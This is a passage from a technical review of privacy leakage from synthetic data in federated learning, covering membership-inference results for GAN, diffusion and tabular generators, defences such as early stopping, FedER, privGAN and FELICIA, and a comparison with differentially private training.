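*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) chose its models for generating human embryo images on both FID and copying. For each model and setting, it compared 50 random samples with every training image, using a network built to detect copied images, and treated a similarity above 0.85 as possible memorisation. It concluded that the models had not memorised the data, but 50 samples are too few to support that. If 1% of a generator's samples were copies, a batch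 of 50 would contain none about 60% of the time.

### Evidence that better generators leak more

The broadest comparison uses tabular data. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran nine generators on 48 public datasets and attacked the output with 13 methods that need at most the samples and some reference data. For each synthetic dataset, they kept the result of the most successful attack.

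| Generator | Type | Mean AUC of the best attack | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer | Language model | 0.594 | 7.2% |
| TabSyn | Diffusion model | 0.569 | 5.8% |
| AdsGAN | GAN | 0.546 | 4.1% |
| CTGAN | GAN | 0.544 | 3.9% |
| PATE-GAN | GAN with differential privacy | 0.536 | 3.8% |

RealTabFormer and TabSyn, the newest of the nine generators, usually produced the best data and leaked the most. The GANs leaked less. Across the generators, average leakage rose with the accuracy of classifiers trained on the samples and with two measures of how closely the samples' distribution matched that of the real data.

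The differences are small, and a generator that leaks nothing would still tend to score above 0.5, because the score is the best of 13 noisy results. For a table of 1,000 rows, the test had only about 100 non-members, so the AUC of a useless attack typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03. The GANs' scores of around 0.54 are therefore hard to distinguish from no leakage. RealTabFormer's 0.594 is more convincing evidence of leakage because it is an average over many datasets.

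*Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) found the same pattern with a single attack. The attack measures how much better a model of the population explains the synthetic data once the candidate's record is added to the reference data. Its AUC against PATE-GAN was about 0.518, the lowest of any generator. PATE-GAN also produced the worst samples, and classifiers trained on them reached an AUC of only about 0.59 on real records. Samples that contain almost no information also reveal little about individual training records.

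*GAN-Leaks* gives the most direct evidence on image GANs. The researchers trained four GANs on 20,000 photographs of faces and measured the FID of each. The table lists these scores with the AUCs of attackers who had access to different parts of the model. The attacks on samples and generators are the paper's own, with calibration, and the attack on the discriminators is from *LOGAN*.

| GAN | FID | Samples only | Generator | Discriminator |
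|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 14.86 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| WGANGP | 24.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| DCGAN | 35.40 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| VAEGAN | 53.08 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

An attacker with only the samples did barely better than guessing against DCGAN and VAEGAN, the two GANs with the poorest images. The researchers suggested that a poor generator cannot reproduce some of its training records well, so the distance from a record to the nearest sample is a weaker sign of whether the record was in the training data.

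These results only weakly support a trade-off. The same attack did only slightly better against the two good GANs, and a difference of 0.03 among four models could have other causes. The number of training images mattered far more. The uncalibrated attack was almost perfect against PGGAN trained on 512 images, but its AUC fell to 0.51 with 20,000.

In diffusion models, leakage rises much more steeply with fidelity. Nasr and colleagues trained diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and attacked them at different stages of training. The attacker had access to the model itself and compared the model's error on a candidate image with the errors of shadow models trained with and without that image. As FID improved during training, the share of training images the attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

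That experiment cannot separate the effect of sample quality from that of training time, because the longer training that improved FID also gave the models more chances to memorise. In Webster and colleagues' GAN, leakage kept growing after fidelity had stopped improving. An observer of a sample exchange also has much less information than an attacker who holds the model.

### Evidence that fidelity does not settle the matter

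Nasr and colleagues also tested how much the samples alone leak. They drew about a million images from each of seven ready-made generators trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and counted how many different training images had near-copies among the samples.

| Generator | Type | FID | Training images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
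| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |

They concluded that better generators tend to memorise more. Among the GANs, the best copied the most and the worst the least, but DiffBigGAN, the second best, copied fewer images than two GANs with FIDs more than twice as high. Across the five GANs, the rank correlation between fidelity, as measured by FID, and number of copies is 0.7. If fidelity and copying were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would occur about one time in nine.

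The comparison between model types is clearer. OpenAI-DDPM, a diffusion model, copied twice as many images as StyleGAN-ADA, a GAN with the same FID. Nasr and colleagues point out that a diffusion model, unlike a GAN's generator, learns by reconstructing its training images. Clients that replace a GAN with a diffusion model of equal FID may therefore leak more.

VAEGAN in the *GAN-Leaks* experiment shows a similar effect. It had the worst FID of the four models, but an attacker with its generator reached the highest AUC, 0.76. This hybrid model is also trained to reconstruct its training records, which pushes it to cover all of them. *GAN-Leaks* attributes the leakage to this objective. The samples revealed almost nothing, so VAEGAN's leakage matters mainly to clients that share generators.

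How likely a record is to leak also depends on the record itself. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a diffusion model reproduced 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, and a StyleGAN trained on half the dataset reproduced 361. Although the two models differed in training method and fidelity, they reproduced 244 of the same images, compared with about ten expected by chance.

*Risk In Context* (2025) reports that leakage from synthetic tables rises roughly steadily with their quality, though several generators depart from this trend. CTGAN and the language model GPT-4o-mini produced data of moderate quality and leaked relatively little. The language model LLaMA 3.3 70B and especially SMOTE leaked more than the usefulness of their data would suggest. SMOTE is an older method that creates each record by picking a point between two similar real ones, without learning a model of the population, so all of its output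 lies close to the training data.

### When pooling records changes both

Another test is to compare central and federated training. A generator trained on everyone's records in one place is usually more faithful than one made by averaging separately trained weights, so it should leak more if fidelity causes leakage.

Bai, Song and Li (2026) found the reverse in *FedEHR-Gen*. They generated intensive-care records for five hospitals with a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct records. Their federated method matches corresponding parts of the hospitals' networks before averaging them, and gives less weight to hospitals whose data differ most from the rest. They compared it with central training and plain FedAvg on two tasks, predicting acute respiratory failure and predicting death. They measured fidelity by the $R^2$ between real and synthetic data (higher is better)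 and risk by a score from a membership inference attack (lower is better).

| Training | Respiratory failure: fidelity / risk | Death: fidelity / risk |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.768 / 0.214 | 0.712 / 0.198 |
| FedEHR-Gen | 0.721 / 0.236 | 0.701 / 0.251 |
| FedAvg | 0.672 / 0.262 | 0.651 / 0.317 |

On both tasks, the more faithful of the three generators leaked less. A second privacy score, based on nearest neighbours, gave the same order. So did a second fidelity score, except on the death task, where FedEHR-Gen did better than central training. FedEHR-Gen's samples were also more useful than FedAvg's. When hospitals added them to their real records, the area under the precision-recall curve was about 0.17 rather than 0.15 for respiratory failure, and 0.41 rather than 0.34 for death.

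One possible reason is that FedEHR-Gen turns its output into records with a decoder that each hospital fine-tunes on its own patients, whereas central training uses patients from all five hospitals to train every part of the generator. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some of the gaps in risk are about as large as the variation between runs. Hospitals that cannot pool their records also cannot use central training, and the risk scores do not include what a hospital would expose by handing its records over.

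A 2025 experiment on 1,540 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, gave a different result. The researchers trained CTGAN and a diffusion model on 12 features per patient, first centrally and then with FedAvg over three, five, seven or ten simulated hospitals. They split the patients evenly, gave most of them to one hospital, or gave the hospitals patients of different ages.

Federation lowered fidelity by up to 21% for CTGAN and up to 62% for the diffusion model, depending on the measure. The similarity between feature correlations in the real and synthetic data was 0.930 for the central CTGAN and between 0.839 and 0.849 for the federated ones. A classifier trained to tell synthetic patients from real ones had an AUC of 0.796 on the central CTGAN's samples and at least 0.938 on the others.

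The researchers concluded that privacy had stayed about the same. They tried four kinds of attack, and for three of them the conclusion fits:

- **Membership inference** found no risk in any set-up, central or federated. A test that always returns zero cannot detect a change in either direction.
- **Attribute inference**, which guesses a patient's missing details from the synthetic data, had a risk of 0.045 for the central CTGAN and between 0.029 and 0.061 for the federated ones. Only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant.
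- **Linkability**, which tries to connect separate pieces of information about the same patient, never exceeded 0.002 for CTGAN.

The fourth attack, singling out, uses the synthetic data to find a combination of features that fits exactly one real patient. Its risk for CTGAN fell significantly in all twelve federated set-ups, from 0.123 to between 0.018 and 0.060. The less faithful samples were safer on this measure, consistent with the trade-off. For the diffusion model, the risk fell significantly only when hospitals had patients of different ages. In some of the other set-ups, the risk hardly changed even though the correlations deteriorated almost as badly.

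The two experiments used different generators, attacks and kinds of data, so comparing them cannot explain why pooling lowered the risk in one and not in the other. Both averaged weights to build one generator trained across all clients. In an exchange like PerFED-GAN or SDA-FL, each GAN trains only on its own client's records, so having few of them is likely to matter more.

### When the trade-off binds

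A client has to trade privacy against fidelity once its generator has learned most of what its fixed set of records shows about the population, because any closer match to the training data must then come from the peculiarities of individual patients. This happens sooner if the client has few records, if the generator reproduces many details, or if the samples have to cover rare cases. The trade-off is hardest for a clinic that holds the only images of a rare tumour, because samples that show other clinics what the tumour looks like also describe the clinic's own patients.

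Fidelity can improve without a loss of privacy when the generator is poor because of problems such as unstable training, mode collapse or badly averaged weights. Fixing these can improve the samples without bringing them closer to particular records. Training on more records improves both fidelity and privacy, provided that the records come from more people.

A high (poor) FID does not prove that a client is still on the safe side of this point, because samples can lack variety or look unnatural while some of them are still close to a patient's record.

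A client can check whether its more useful samples also leak more by saving its generator at intervals during training. For each saved version, it measures how accurately a classifier trained on the samples labels real records that the generator never saw, and how many members an attack finds at a low false-positive rate. If accuracy is still rising and the attack is not improving, there is no trade-off yet. If both are improving, the client has to choose between more useful samples and less leakage. If only the attack is improving, further training increases leakage without making the samples more useful. A client with few records should repeat the measurements with different records set aside.

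Receivers may also get the accuracy they need from samples well below the best fidelity a client can reach. In SDA-FL's comparison of two GANs, a much better FID barely changed the final accuracy. Both sets of samples were poor, so the result may not hold for better generators.

The trade-off can be milder for a group of clients than for any one client. Good samples expose a client's patients most in its scarcest classes, but another client may have thousands of records of the same class and can supply better samples at less risk to each person. The group has to choose between useful samples and patients' privacy only for classes that are scarce at every client.

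## Lowering leakage without a formal guarantee

A client can lower leakage by stopping GAN training early, by penalising samples that resemble real records, by training several generators whose samples are hard to tell apart, or by sending fewer samples and removing near-copies. None of these measures guarantees a limit on what an attack can find, so the only evidence for each is the tests researchers have run.

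### Stopping GAN training early

Stopping the GAN's training early is the easiest measure to apply. It saves computing time, and the client accepts worse samples in the hope that they reveal less.

Cao and colleagues tested whether low-quality samples still help in PerFED-GAN by repeating their CIFAR-100 experiment with different numbers of GAN training rounds. Longer training gave better samples and larger accuracy gains, but the gains after short training were not much smaller. They reported the gains only in a plot, without stating the values. They conclude that clients need only low-quality GANs, and that these protect the data and save time.

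Cao and colleagues ran no attack to measure leakage from the samples. They inferred from the samples' poor quality that they leaked little, but poor samples can still lie close to a private record. Two features of PerFED-GAN also weaken early stopping as a protection. The discriminator trains on the private records before GAN training starts, so from the first step it may steer the generator towards records it has memorised. Clients also retrain the generator in every round, so 10 passes over the data per round add up to 1,000 after 100 rounds.

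A client should stop training its GAN no later than when FID stops improving, because the leakage that Webster and colleagues measured kept growing after that point. *TableGAN-MCA* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) also found that its attack on GAN-generated tables worked better the longer the GAN had trained.

The right stopping point depends on how many records the client has. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero and Sclocchi, 2025) found that diffusion models learn to generalise before they start to memorise, and that the time at which memorisation begins is proportional to the number of training records. If it begins after 100,000 steps with 50,000 records, it should begin after 1,000 steps with 500. At a fixed batch size, both correspond to the same number of passes over the data, so clients that want a common limit should set it in passes. A small client may then have to stop before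 its generator has learned to produce anything useful. For GANs, Yang and E's simplified analysis implies a much weaker dependence, on the cube root of the number of records, so each client should find its own stopping point by running privacy attacks on saved versions of its generator.

Stopping training early can greatly reduce membership inference, but even at a well-chosen point it leaves some records exposed. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) tested an attack on digit classifiers whose training was stopped before their test accuracy levelled off. After 1,000 passes, the attack found 6.14% of the members it targeted, and 72.27% of the records it flagged were members. After 10,000 passes, it found 73.88% with a precision of 93.36%, while the classifier's accuracy had improved only slightly.

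### Penalising resemblance to real records

Pennisi, Proietto Salanitri and colleagues (2022), in *FedER*, build privacy into the generator's training objective. In their protocol, hospitals send classifiers and synthetic images directly to one another, without a server. Each hospital trains a GAN designed for small datasets and adds a term to the generator's loss that rewards distance from real images. For a batch of $b$ real images $x^{(r)}$ and $b$ synthetic images $x^{(s)}$, the term is

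$$\mathcal{L}_{PP} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x^{(r)}}\sum_{x^{(s)}} \text{LPIPS}\left(x^{(r)}, x^{(s)}\right)$$

and the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{G} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{PP}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the usual loss for fooling the discriminator. Because training lowers the whole expression, subtracting the distance pushes the samples away from the real images. Pennisi and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 3 and chose 1 as the best compromise between image quality and distance.

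The training has two stages:

1. The hospital trains the GAN without the penalty until FID has not improved for 10,000 iterations.
2. It switches the penalty on and continues until FID is 2.5 times its value at the end of the first stage.

If the first stage ends at an FID of 20, the second ends at 50. This rule fixes how much fidelity the hospital gives up but not how much privacy it gains, so the second stage can end while the generator still produces copies. The first stage also runs past the point where FID levels off, so the second has to undo memorisation that stopping earlier might have prevented.

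The penalty can miss a copied image because it adds up the distances between all the real and synthetic images in a batch. A batch of 32 real and 32 synthetic images contains 1,024 pairs. If one synthetic image is an exact copy of a real one, only one of those distances falls to zero, and the total drops by about 0.1%, which hardly affects the loss. Even this small drop occurs only when the original is in the batch, which happens in about one batch in 16 if the hospital has 500 images.

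A second problem comes from adding up all the distances. LPIPS is a sum of squared differences between features. Let $s$ be the features of a synthetic image, $r_1, \dots, r_b$ those of the real images in the batch, and $\bar r$ their average. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{b} \lVert s - r_i \rVert^2 = b\,\lVert s - \bar r \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{b} \lVert r_i - \bar r \rVert^2$$

The last term does not depend on the synthetic image. The penalty therefore pushes each sample away from the average of the real images, regardless of where the individual records lie. It can even favour copies of unusual patients. Suppose four real images each have a single feature, with values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The squared distances to these images add up to 59 for a new, typical sample with value 2.5 and to 194 for an exact copy of the image with value 10, so the copy gets the lower loss.

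Penalizing generated samples that fall within a threshold distance of their nearest real image would directly discourage copying. The client would have to compare each sample with all its records, not just those in the batch.

The penalty in FedER's loss also lets real images affect the generator's updates directly, not only through the discriminator, so training the discriminator with differential privacy would no longer protect both networks.

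Pennisi and colleagues tested FedER on detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays, 662 from Shenzhen and 138 from Montgomery County, and melanoma in three collections of skin images. Each hospital drew 512 synthetic images before the exchange began. In each of 100 rounds, it sent them with its current classifier to another hospital chosen at random, which trained the classifier further on equal numbers of its own images and synthetic ones. The table gives the mean accuracy, in per cent, over the hospitals' test sets.

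| Training | Tuberculosis | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 86.16 | 78.40 |
| Real images in one place | 80.22 | 77.64 |
| Synthetic images in one place | 78.13 | 61.01 |
| Real and synthetic images in one place | 86.03 | 78.48 |
| FedAvg | 77.82 | 73.33 |
| FedER | 83.41 | 78.36 |
| FedER, sending samples but no classifiers | 82.76 | not reported |
| FedER, training classifiers on synthetic images only | 77.74 | not reported |

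Keeping the classifiers local lowered the mean tuberculosis score by 0.65 percentage points. This difference is too small to matter, since Montgomery's test set has only about 28 images and one image changes the mean by almost 2 points. A hospital that worries about privacy should keep its classifiers local, because a classifier trained on real images can leak information even if the GAN is trained with a privacy penalty.

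Hospitals that trained alone did best on their own test images, but the exchange helped classifiers work on images from elsewhere. On Shenzhen's test images, the two hospitals' classifiers averaged 66.15% accuracy when the hospitals trained alone, 78.84% when they exchanged only samples, and 80.54% with full FedER.

On the melanoma task, synthetic images improved accuracy over guessing by only about 40% as much as real images did. Guessing gives 50%, because the test sets had equal numbers of images with and without melanoma. Real images raised accuracy 27.64 points above that level, and synthetic images raised it 11.01 points. Pennisi and colleagues did not repeat the test with samples from a GAN trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not be the cause of the gap.

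For each Shenzhen training image, Pennisi and colleagues searched the generator's internal inputs for the one whose output came closest to the image by LPIPS. Without the penalty, the generator could reproduce many training images almost exactly, while with it the closest outputs were clearly different. This test is stricter than inspecting 512 samples because it also covers images the generator could produce but did not.

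However, the test uses the same distance that the penalty trained the generator to increase. It was not repeated with images the GAN had never seen, which would have shown whether training images were still easier to reproduce than other people's images. The evaluation also included no membership attack. Even with a larger distance, a generated sample could still be a new image of a patient in the training data.

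### Training generators that are hard to tell apart

FedER's penalty compares samples with real records. Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, instead compare generators with one another. The client splits its records at random into $N$ parts and trains a separate generator $G_i$ and discriminator $D_i$ on each. An additional network, the privacy discriminator $D_p$, receives synthetic samples and guesses which generator made them. The generators train to fool it as well as their own discriminators:

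$$\min_{G_1,\dots,G_N}\;\max_{D_p}\;\max_{D_1,\dots,D_N}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\{ V(G_i, D_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log D_p^i(G_i(z))\right] \right\}$$

Here $V$ is the objective of an ordinary GAN, $D_p^i$ is the probability that $D_p$ assigns to generator $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of privacy against fidelity.

Suppose a skin clinic splits its 500 patients into two halves and trains a generator on each, and one patient in the first half has a distinctive scar. If the first generator draws the scar in 1% of its samples and the second in 0.01%, the best privacy discriminator assigns a 99% probability that a sample with the scar came from the first. The first generator can lower its loss by not drawing the scar. Malignant moles tend to be wider in both halves, so this pattern doesn't help the discriminator identify the source, and both generators can keep it.

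With the best possible discriminators, the generators' task is equivalent to minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{JSD}(p_i, p_{g_i}) + \frac{N\lambda}{2}\,\text{JSD}(p_{g_1},\dots,p_{g_N})$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution of the records in part $i$, $p_{g_i}$ is that of generator $i$'s samples, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much distributions differ. The first sum pulls each generator towards its own records, and the second term pulls the generators towards one another. With unlimited records, every part would look the same and the second term would cost nothing.

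The client has to split the records by patient. If photographs of one patient's scar fall into both halves, both generators may learn it and the privacy discriminator has nothing to detect. Splitting also leaves each generator with fewer records, which makes memorisation more likely, so part of the penalty's effect only offsets that increase.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained the GANs on a tenth of each dataset. They then attacked privGAN using 100,000 synthetic samples and Hilprecht and colleagues' method, which tries to tell a set of training images from a set of unseen ones. The table gives the attack's accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 50.

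| Dataset | Ordinary GAN | privGAN, $\lambda = 0.1$ | privGAN, $\lambda = 1$ | privGAN, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 79 | 71 | 68 | 56 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 75 | 73 | 70 | 64 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 77 | 66 | 57 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 62 | 61 | 56 | 52 |

Stronger penalties reduced leakage on every dataset, but the weakest one did little on clothing and photographs. On digits and clothing, classifiers trained on the samples lost almost no accuracy at a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.1$ or 1, and more at 10. Some classes also became over-represented in the samples as $\lambda$ rose. The paper's claim of protection with little loss of utility therefore holds best at settings where the attack on digits and clothing was still right about 70% of the time. The accuracy and leakage tests also used different models. The accuracy tests used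 a separate privGAN for each class, trained on the full training sets, where there was less to memorise.

The gain against attacks on the discriminators was larger. On digits, the share of true members among the images the attacker picked fell from 46.7% to 14.4% at $\lambda = 0.1$, where random guessing would give 10%. This gain matters less to a client that sends only samples. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend this approach and suggest drawing each sample from a randomly chosen generator.

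*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020), a study of classifiers, proposes comparing any defence that reduces accuracy with simply stopping training early. Mukherjee and colleagues came close to this when they showed that privGAN's discriminators leaked less than an ordinary GAN's after the same number of passes through the training data. But neither they nor Pennisi and colleagues made the fair comparison, which is with an ordinary GAN stopped early enough to produce equally useful samples.

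**Sharing between two owners.** privGAN was designed for one owner with one dataset, but different clients can each supply one part of the data. *Private data sharing between decentralized users through the privGAN architecture* (Rajotte and Ng, 2020) gives the example of two banks that each hold too few forged signatures to train a fraud detector. Each bank keeps its records, generator and discriminator private. The banks share only the privacy discriminator, which receives synthetic samples and never real ones.

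Rajotte and Ng tested this with handwritten digits, giving each owner between 1% and 50% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary GAN trained on about 5% or less produced noise, and a classifier trained on its output did little better than guessing. With privGAN, an owner with that little data could generate recognisable digits even when the other owner also had little. If the other owner had 25% of the data, privGAN helped owners with less than about 20%. It did not improve accuracy for an owner with 40%. Attacks on privGAN's discriminators did about as well as guessing, but Rajotte and Ng did not attack the samples.

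The shared privacy discriminator is itself a risk. Mukherjee and colleagues strongly advise against releasing it, because its ability to recognise the source of a sample could help an attacker infer membership. Each bank in the two-bank arrangement needs the network throughout training. The banks may trust each other enough to share it, but they should count it as part of what they expose.

**FELICIA and clients with different data.** privGAN assumes that the parts of its training data come from the same distribution, but data from different clients in a federation rarely does. *Reducing bias and increasing utility by federated generative modeling of medical images* (Rajotte, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) extends privGAN to FELICIA, which gives each site its own weight $\lambda_i$. A large weight pushes the generator of a hospital with few and skewed records towards the other hospital's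 samples, while a small weight keeps the generator of a hospital with good data from imitating poorer samples.

FELICIA fails when the sites' data do not overlap. Rajotte and colleagues split the images of one digit into two clusters by handwriting style and gave each site one cluster. Both generators then produced only images on the border between the clusters. A site's own discriminator rejects images unlike that site's records, and the privacy discriminator penalises images that reveal their source, so only border images satisfy both. FELICIA can help a client that has a few records of a class, but not one that has none. This is a serious limitation because clients gain most from synthetic samples when they lack whole classes.

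The medical test used photographs of skin lesions. The hospital that needed help had 300 images of benign lesions and 300 of cancerous ones, but only 10 of the benign images showed ordinary moles, by far the most common kind of lesion in the collection. The helping hospital had the rest of the training images. Each figure below is for a classifier trained only on the data named in the column and tested on real images. AUC here measures how well the classifier separates cancerous from benign lesions, and the other rows give its accuracy on each kind of lesion.

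| Measure | Hospital's real images | Ordinary GAN | FELICIA, equal weights | FELICIA, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary moles (benign) | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Melanoma | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

FELICIA had the best AUC, but an ordinary GAN trained on the first hospital's images did as well on ordinary moles, so the improvement there did not come from the other hospital's data. The classifier trained on FELICIA's samples also recognised fewer cases of both types of cancer than the one trained on real images. However, the FELICIA classifier's higher AUC means it ranked lesions better, so a hospital could recover some of the missed cancers by lowering the threshold for flagging a lesion.

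Rajotte and colleagues did not report testing FELICIA against any attack. They chose the weights and the five best versions of the generator by how accurate the resulting classifiers were on held-out real images. In privGAN, $\lambda$ was a privacy setting, but they used it to improve the samples, and nobody has measured how the chosen values affect leakage. They also ran both hospitals on one system, so the method remains untested across separate sites.

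### Sending fewer samples

A client can limit how much of its generator's knowledge gets out by sending fewer samples. The earlier calculation with a clinic that reproduces only averages assumed an unlimited supply. With $M$ samples, each average that the attacker computes also contains random error from the sampling, and the AUC for a typical person falls to about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n\,(1 + n/M)}}\right)$$

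where $n$ is the number of records and $d$ the number of independent features. For 500 records and 2,000 features, this gives:

| Samples sent | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.84 |
| 2,500 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 |

Sending fewer samples helps against this attack only if the client sends far fewer samples than it has records. Sending 2,500 samples, as a PerFED-GAN client does in each round, protects hardly any better than publishing the generator.

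Halving the number of shared samples halves the expected number of near-copies among them. FedER's results suggest that a small set can be enough. Averaged over the two hospitals' classifiers, accuracy on Shenzhen's test images was 70.62% without synthetic images, 80.46% with 256 from each hospital, and 82.08% with 2,048. If 1% of the samples were near-copies, the smaller set would contain about three and the larger about 20. The results on Montgomery's test images give less support for a small set, since accuracy kept rising from 81.67% to 88.67%, but there were only about 28 of these images.

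The limit on shared samples has to cover the whole exchange rather than each round. In FedER it does, because each hospital draws its set once and sends the same images every time, which reveals nothing new. The limit does not protect a person whose record the generator copies unusually often, because a few hundred samples may be enough to reveal it.

### Removing near-copies

Before sharing samples, a client can compare each one with all its real records and discard any that are too close. The distance measure should ignore small changes such as blur or mirroring. To set a threshold, the client can measure the distances between real images of different patients and flag any sample that is closer to a record than almost all of those pairs are to each other. A person should then review the flagged samples. If a generator makes 25 near-copies in 2,500 samples and the filter removes 20 of them,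 the chance that the shared set exposes a given patient among 500 drops from about 4.9% to about 1%.

The filter removes recognisable copies, but it does not remove new pictures of real patients or the traces that a record leaves in averages. It also uses the private records again, so the gaps it leaves among the samples can reveal where those records were.

This danger is greatest for tables with few columns. Hu and colleagues trained GANs on US census records and found that 16.9% of a synthetic table, or 5,350 rows, exactly matched rows in the training data. Many of these matches are not memorised, because any good generator would produce common combinations of age, job and education. Of the synthetic rows that appeared more than three times, about 96% were in the training data.

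Suppose 0.4% of the population has a particular combination of attributes. A set of 2,500 synthetic people should contain about ten with that combination, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 20,000. If a client removes every synthetic row that matches a training record, the receiver can notice that the combination is missing and conclude that someone with exactly those attributes was in the training data, which is what the filter was meant to hide. The filter also removes the most common kinds of people, which makes the table less useful.

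Sending the unfiltered table can still reveal training rows. Hu and colleagues' attack needs only the synthetic table. The attacker trains a second GAN on it, draws samples from that GAN, and labels those that match the first synthetic table. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict matches from features such as how often a row appears, and applies it to the published rows. At a confidence of about 80%, the attack recovered 36.1% of the training rows that the census table contained. A client with such a table could merge categories into broader ones before training, so that each combination describes many people.

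The gaps left by a filter are much harder to see in images, because few samples would fall near any given record anyway. Filtering is therefore worthwhile for images. But if a client finds many copies, the generator's other samples are probably also closer to the training records, so going back to an earlier version of the generator and testing again is safer than deleting the copies and sending the rest.

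### How such measures fared against differentially private training

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested four methods that train a classifier on substitutes for private data and offer no formal guarantee:

- **Coreset selection** trains on a chosen subset of the real images.
- **Dataset distillation** adjusts a small set of images until a network that trains on them behaves like one that trained on the private data.
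- **Data-free knowledge distillation** trains a classifier on the private data, then a generator whose images suit that classifier. A second classifier learns from the generated images and the first classifier's predictions.
- **Diffusion** adapts a ready-made image generator to the private data and replaces every private image with a generated one.

None of them is a GAN exchange, and the attacker sees only the final classifier, not the synthetic images. The results are therefore most relevant to leakage from the receivers' classifiers.

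The private data were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Zhao and Zhang gave 500 of them wrong labels to stand in for the most vulnerable records. For most methods they trained 32 classifiers, with each mislabelled image in the training data of half of them. They then used a shadow-model attack to try to identify which classifiers had trained on which mislabelled images. The baseline was DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on a training step and adds random noise.

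| Method | Test accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 94.78% | 100% | 1 |
| Coreset selection | 92.57% | 72.94% | 2.9 |
| Data-free knowledge distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% | 2.9 |
| Diffusion | 82.64% | 12.65% | 385.4 |
| Dataset distillation, started from public images | 80.42% | 0.18% | 39.7 |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% | 1.9 |
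| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 83.26% | 0.40% | 0.4 |

Zhao and Zhang concluded that none of the four offered a better trade-off than DP-SGD. Diffusion is the clearest case, since it was slightly less accurate than DP-SGD and leaked about 30 times as much. Dataset distillation leaked a little less than DP-SGD, but its classifier was 2.84 points less accurate and took about 100 times as long to produce. Knowledge distillation was 1.73 points more accurate than the better DP-SGD model but leaked almost five times as much.

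Knowledge distillation is the closest of the four to a sample exchange, because a classifier trained on private records shapes the synthetic images and labels them, much as in PerFED-GAN and SDA-FL. The second classifier never saw a private image, yet it revealed 43.38% of the mislabelled ones. One synthetic image had a structural similarity of 0.17 to its corresponding private image, where 1 means identical, so a filter for near-copies would have let it through. However, the first classifier's outputs for the two images had a correlation of almost 0.999.

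When one version of dataset distillation started from private images, the synthetic images visibly resembled the private ones, but a membership attack found only 1.51% of the members. A client therefore needs to run both a membership attack and a search for copies.

Mislabelled records are not a good test for every generator. A GAN that ignores labels cannot learn a wrong one, so a client using such a GAN should plant unusual-looking records instead. In the diffusion experiment, images generated from text descriptions leaked hardly anything about the mislabelled records, which Zhao and Zhang attribute partly to the text prompts being less sensitive to wrong labels.

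Mukherjee and colleagues had judged their own method, privGAN, more favourably. On images of digits and clothing, its samples were more useful than those of a GAN trained with differential privacy for most levels of attack success. But they measured only the average success of an attack on the discriminators, which can be low even when a few records are exposed. Nobody has run a test like Zhao and Zhang's on privGAN, FELICIA or FedER.

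The DP-SGD models in that test had no useful guarantee either. Their privacy parameter ε was about 44 million for the medium model and 180 million for the more accurate one, so large that the formal limit allows even a perfect attack. In practice, though, DP-SGD worked better than the four synthetic-data methods by limiting each record's influence and adding a tiny amount of noise. A limit that also holds against future attacks requires far more noise, and the accuracies in the table do not include the resulting loss of accuracy.

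## Training the generator with differential privacy

A client can train its GAN's discriminator with differential privacy to limit what any attack, including one not yet invented, can extract from its samples. The method caps each record's influence on training and adds random noise to hide what remains. The noise also makes the samples worse, and clients with few records need the most noise.

### What ε and δ limit

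Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as training a GAN and drawing samples from it. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A small ε keeps the two probabilities close, so the samples would have looked much the same without the record.

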